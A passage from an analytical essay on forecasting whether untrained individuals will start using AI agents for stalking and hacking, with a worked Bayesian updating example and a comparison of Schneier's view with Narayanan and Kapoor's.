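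The list omits a better signal for phone tools, which is the same code reaching a less powerful class of user. Google had seen Coruna change hands by summer 2025, about eight months before DarkSword leaked, but the public learned of this only about three weeks before the leak. The amount of warning the public gets can therefore depend on how soon the company that notices the signal publishes it.

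In both cases the method spread, so neither shows how often an indicator gives a false alarm. Kristin Paget's imitation phone mast and the 2017 advertising experiment were also cheap demonstrations, but there is little sign that lone individuals went on to use either method widely. Of the three cheap demonstrations, only face search led to common use. Low cost is an early but unreliable signal, and it becomes more convincing when someone starts to sell the result.

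### Revising a forecast

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that untrained people are beginning to use AI agents to track strangers. Then three unrelated services appear that claim to do this. Say the chance of seeing three such services is 60% if the practice is spreading and 15% if it is not, for example because the sellers are exaggerating. Their appearance is then four times as likely if the practice is spreading.

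In 100 such situations, the spread would be under way in 20, and the services would appear in 12 of those. It would not be under way in the other 80, and the services would appear in 12 of those too. Half of the cases with services are therefore real, so the estimate should rise to 50%. The general formula, with p for the starting estimate and L for how many times likelier the evidence is, is

new estimate = p × L ÷ (p × L + 1 − p).

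With p = 0.2 and L = 4, this is 0.8 ÷ 1.6 = 0.5. If no services appear, the estimate should fall, because their absence is likelier when there is no spread:

| Starting estimate | If the services appear | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 5% |
| 20% | 50% | 11% |
| 35% | 68% | 20% |

The usual mistake is to count the same evidence more than once. Several companies and news outlets described the Mexican breach. Someone who treated three of those accounts as separate signals, each four times as likely if surveillance is spreading to individuals as if it isn't, would raise their estimate of a spread from 20% to 94%. Counting the breach once justifies 50% at most. Cost, lag and task length can also change together when one strong open-weight model comes out, so they aren't three independent signs either. Evidence already included in a starting estimate can't raise it again. For example,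 the 35% estimate for remote entry to an updated phone already includes the Firefox experiments.

The ratio of four is a judgement, because there are too few past cases to calculate it. Writing it down before the evidence arrives makes it harder to adjust later to suit a conclusion.

### Does access soon become harm?

In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, Schneier argues that AI lets people do serious damage with a computer without the skill this used to take. People who spend years learning a profession usually absorb its ethics too, but AI gives the ability to people who have neither the training nor the ethics. He expects safeguards to fail because people will share open models that lack them, and thinks reporting suspicious users to the authorities would gain "a few months at best".

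Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI's effects depend on adoption, which is slower than progress in capability because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for instance, took decades to reorganise around electric motors.

Much of that argument concerns organisations, and a stalker doesn't have to reorganise a workplace or meet safety requirements. FindFace became popular within months. But individuals may also lack a motive, fear arrest or never learn that a tool exists, and almost none of them took up the imitation phone mast. The difference may be that FindFace was a finished product, while people had to build the mast themselves. If so, Schneier's view fits capabilities that someone packages for sale, and Narayanan and Kapoor's fits those that still take effort.

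Services, lone operators and caseloads are the useful indicators for telling which of the two views is right. Cost, lag and task length don't help, because both views allow for rapid progress in the models. For hacking, a possible starting date is late August 2026, when GLM-5.3's weights were released. If Schneier is right, break-ins by unskilled people working alone should become noticeably more common within a year or two of that date. On the slower view, the models would keep improving for several years while the three indicators barely changed.

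A randomised trial of novices with and without AI would make the comparison fairer. If AI gave them no advantage, flat caseloads would support neither view, because untrained people would not yet have gained the ability. If it gave them a large advantage and caseloads still stayed flat, slow adoption would be the likelier explanation. Defences could also keep caseloads down. Karnofsky makes this point about fraud, where early cases might lead banks to improve detection before losses became very large. Alerts for unknown Bluetooth trackers are a similar response to stalking.

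Court figures will be slow to show whether individuals are using AI agents for surveillance. Dadig began stalking the women in May 2025, and the judge sentenced him 17 months later, even though police arrested him within the year. At that pace, someone who began stalking when GLM-5.3 came out would not be sentenced until early 2028.
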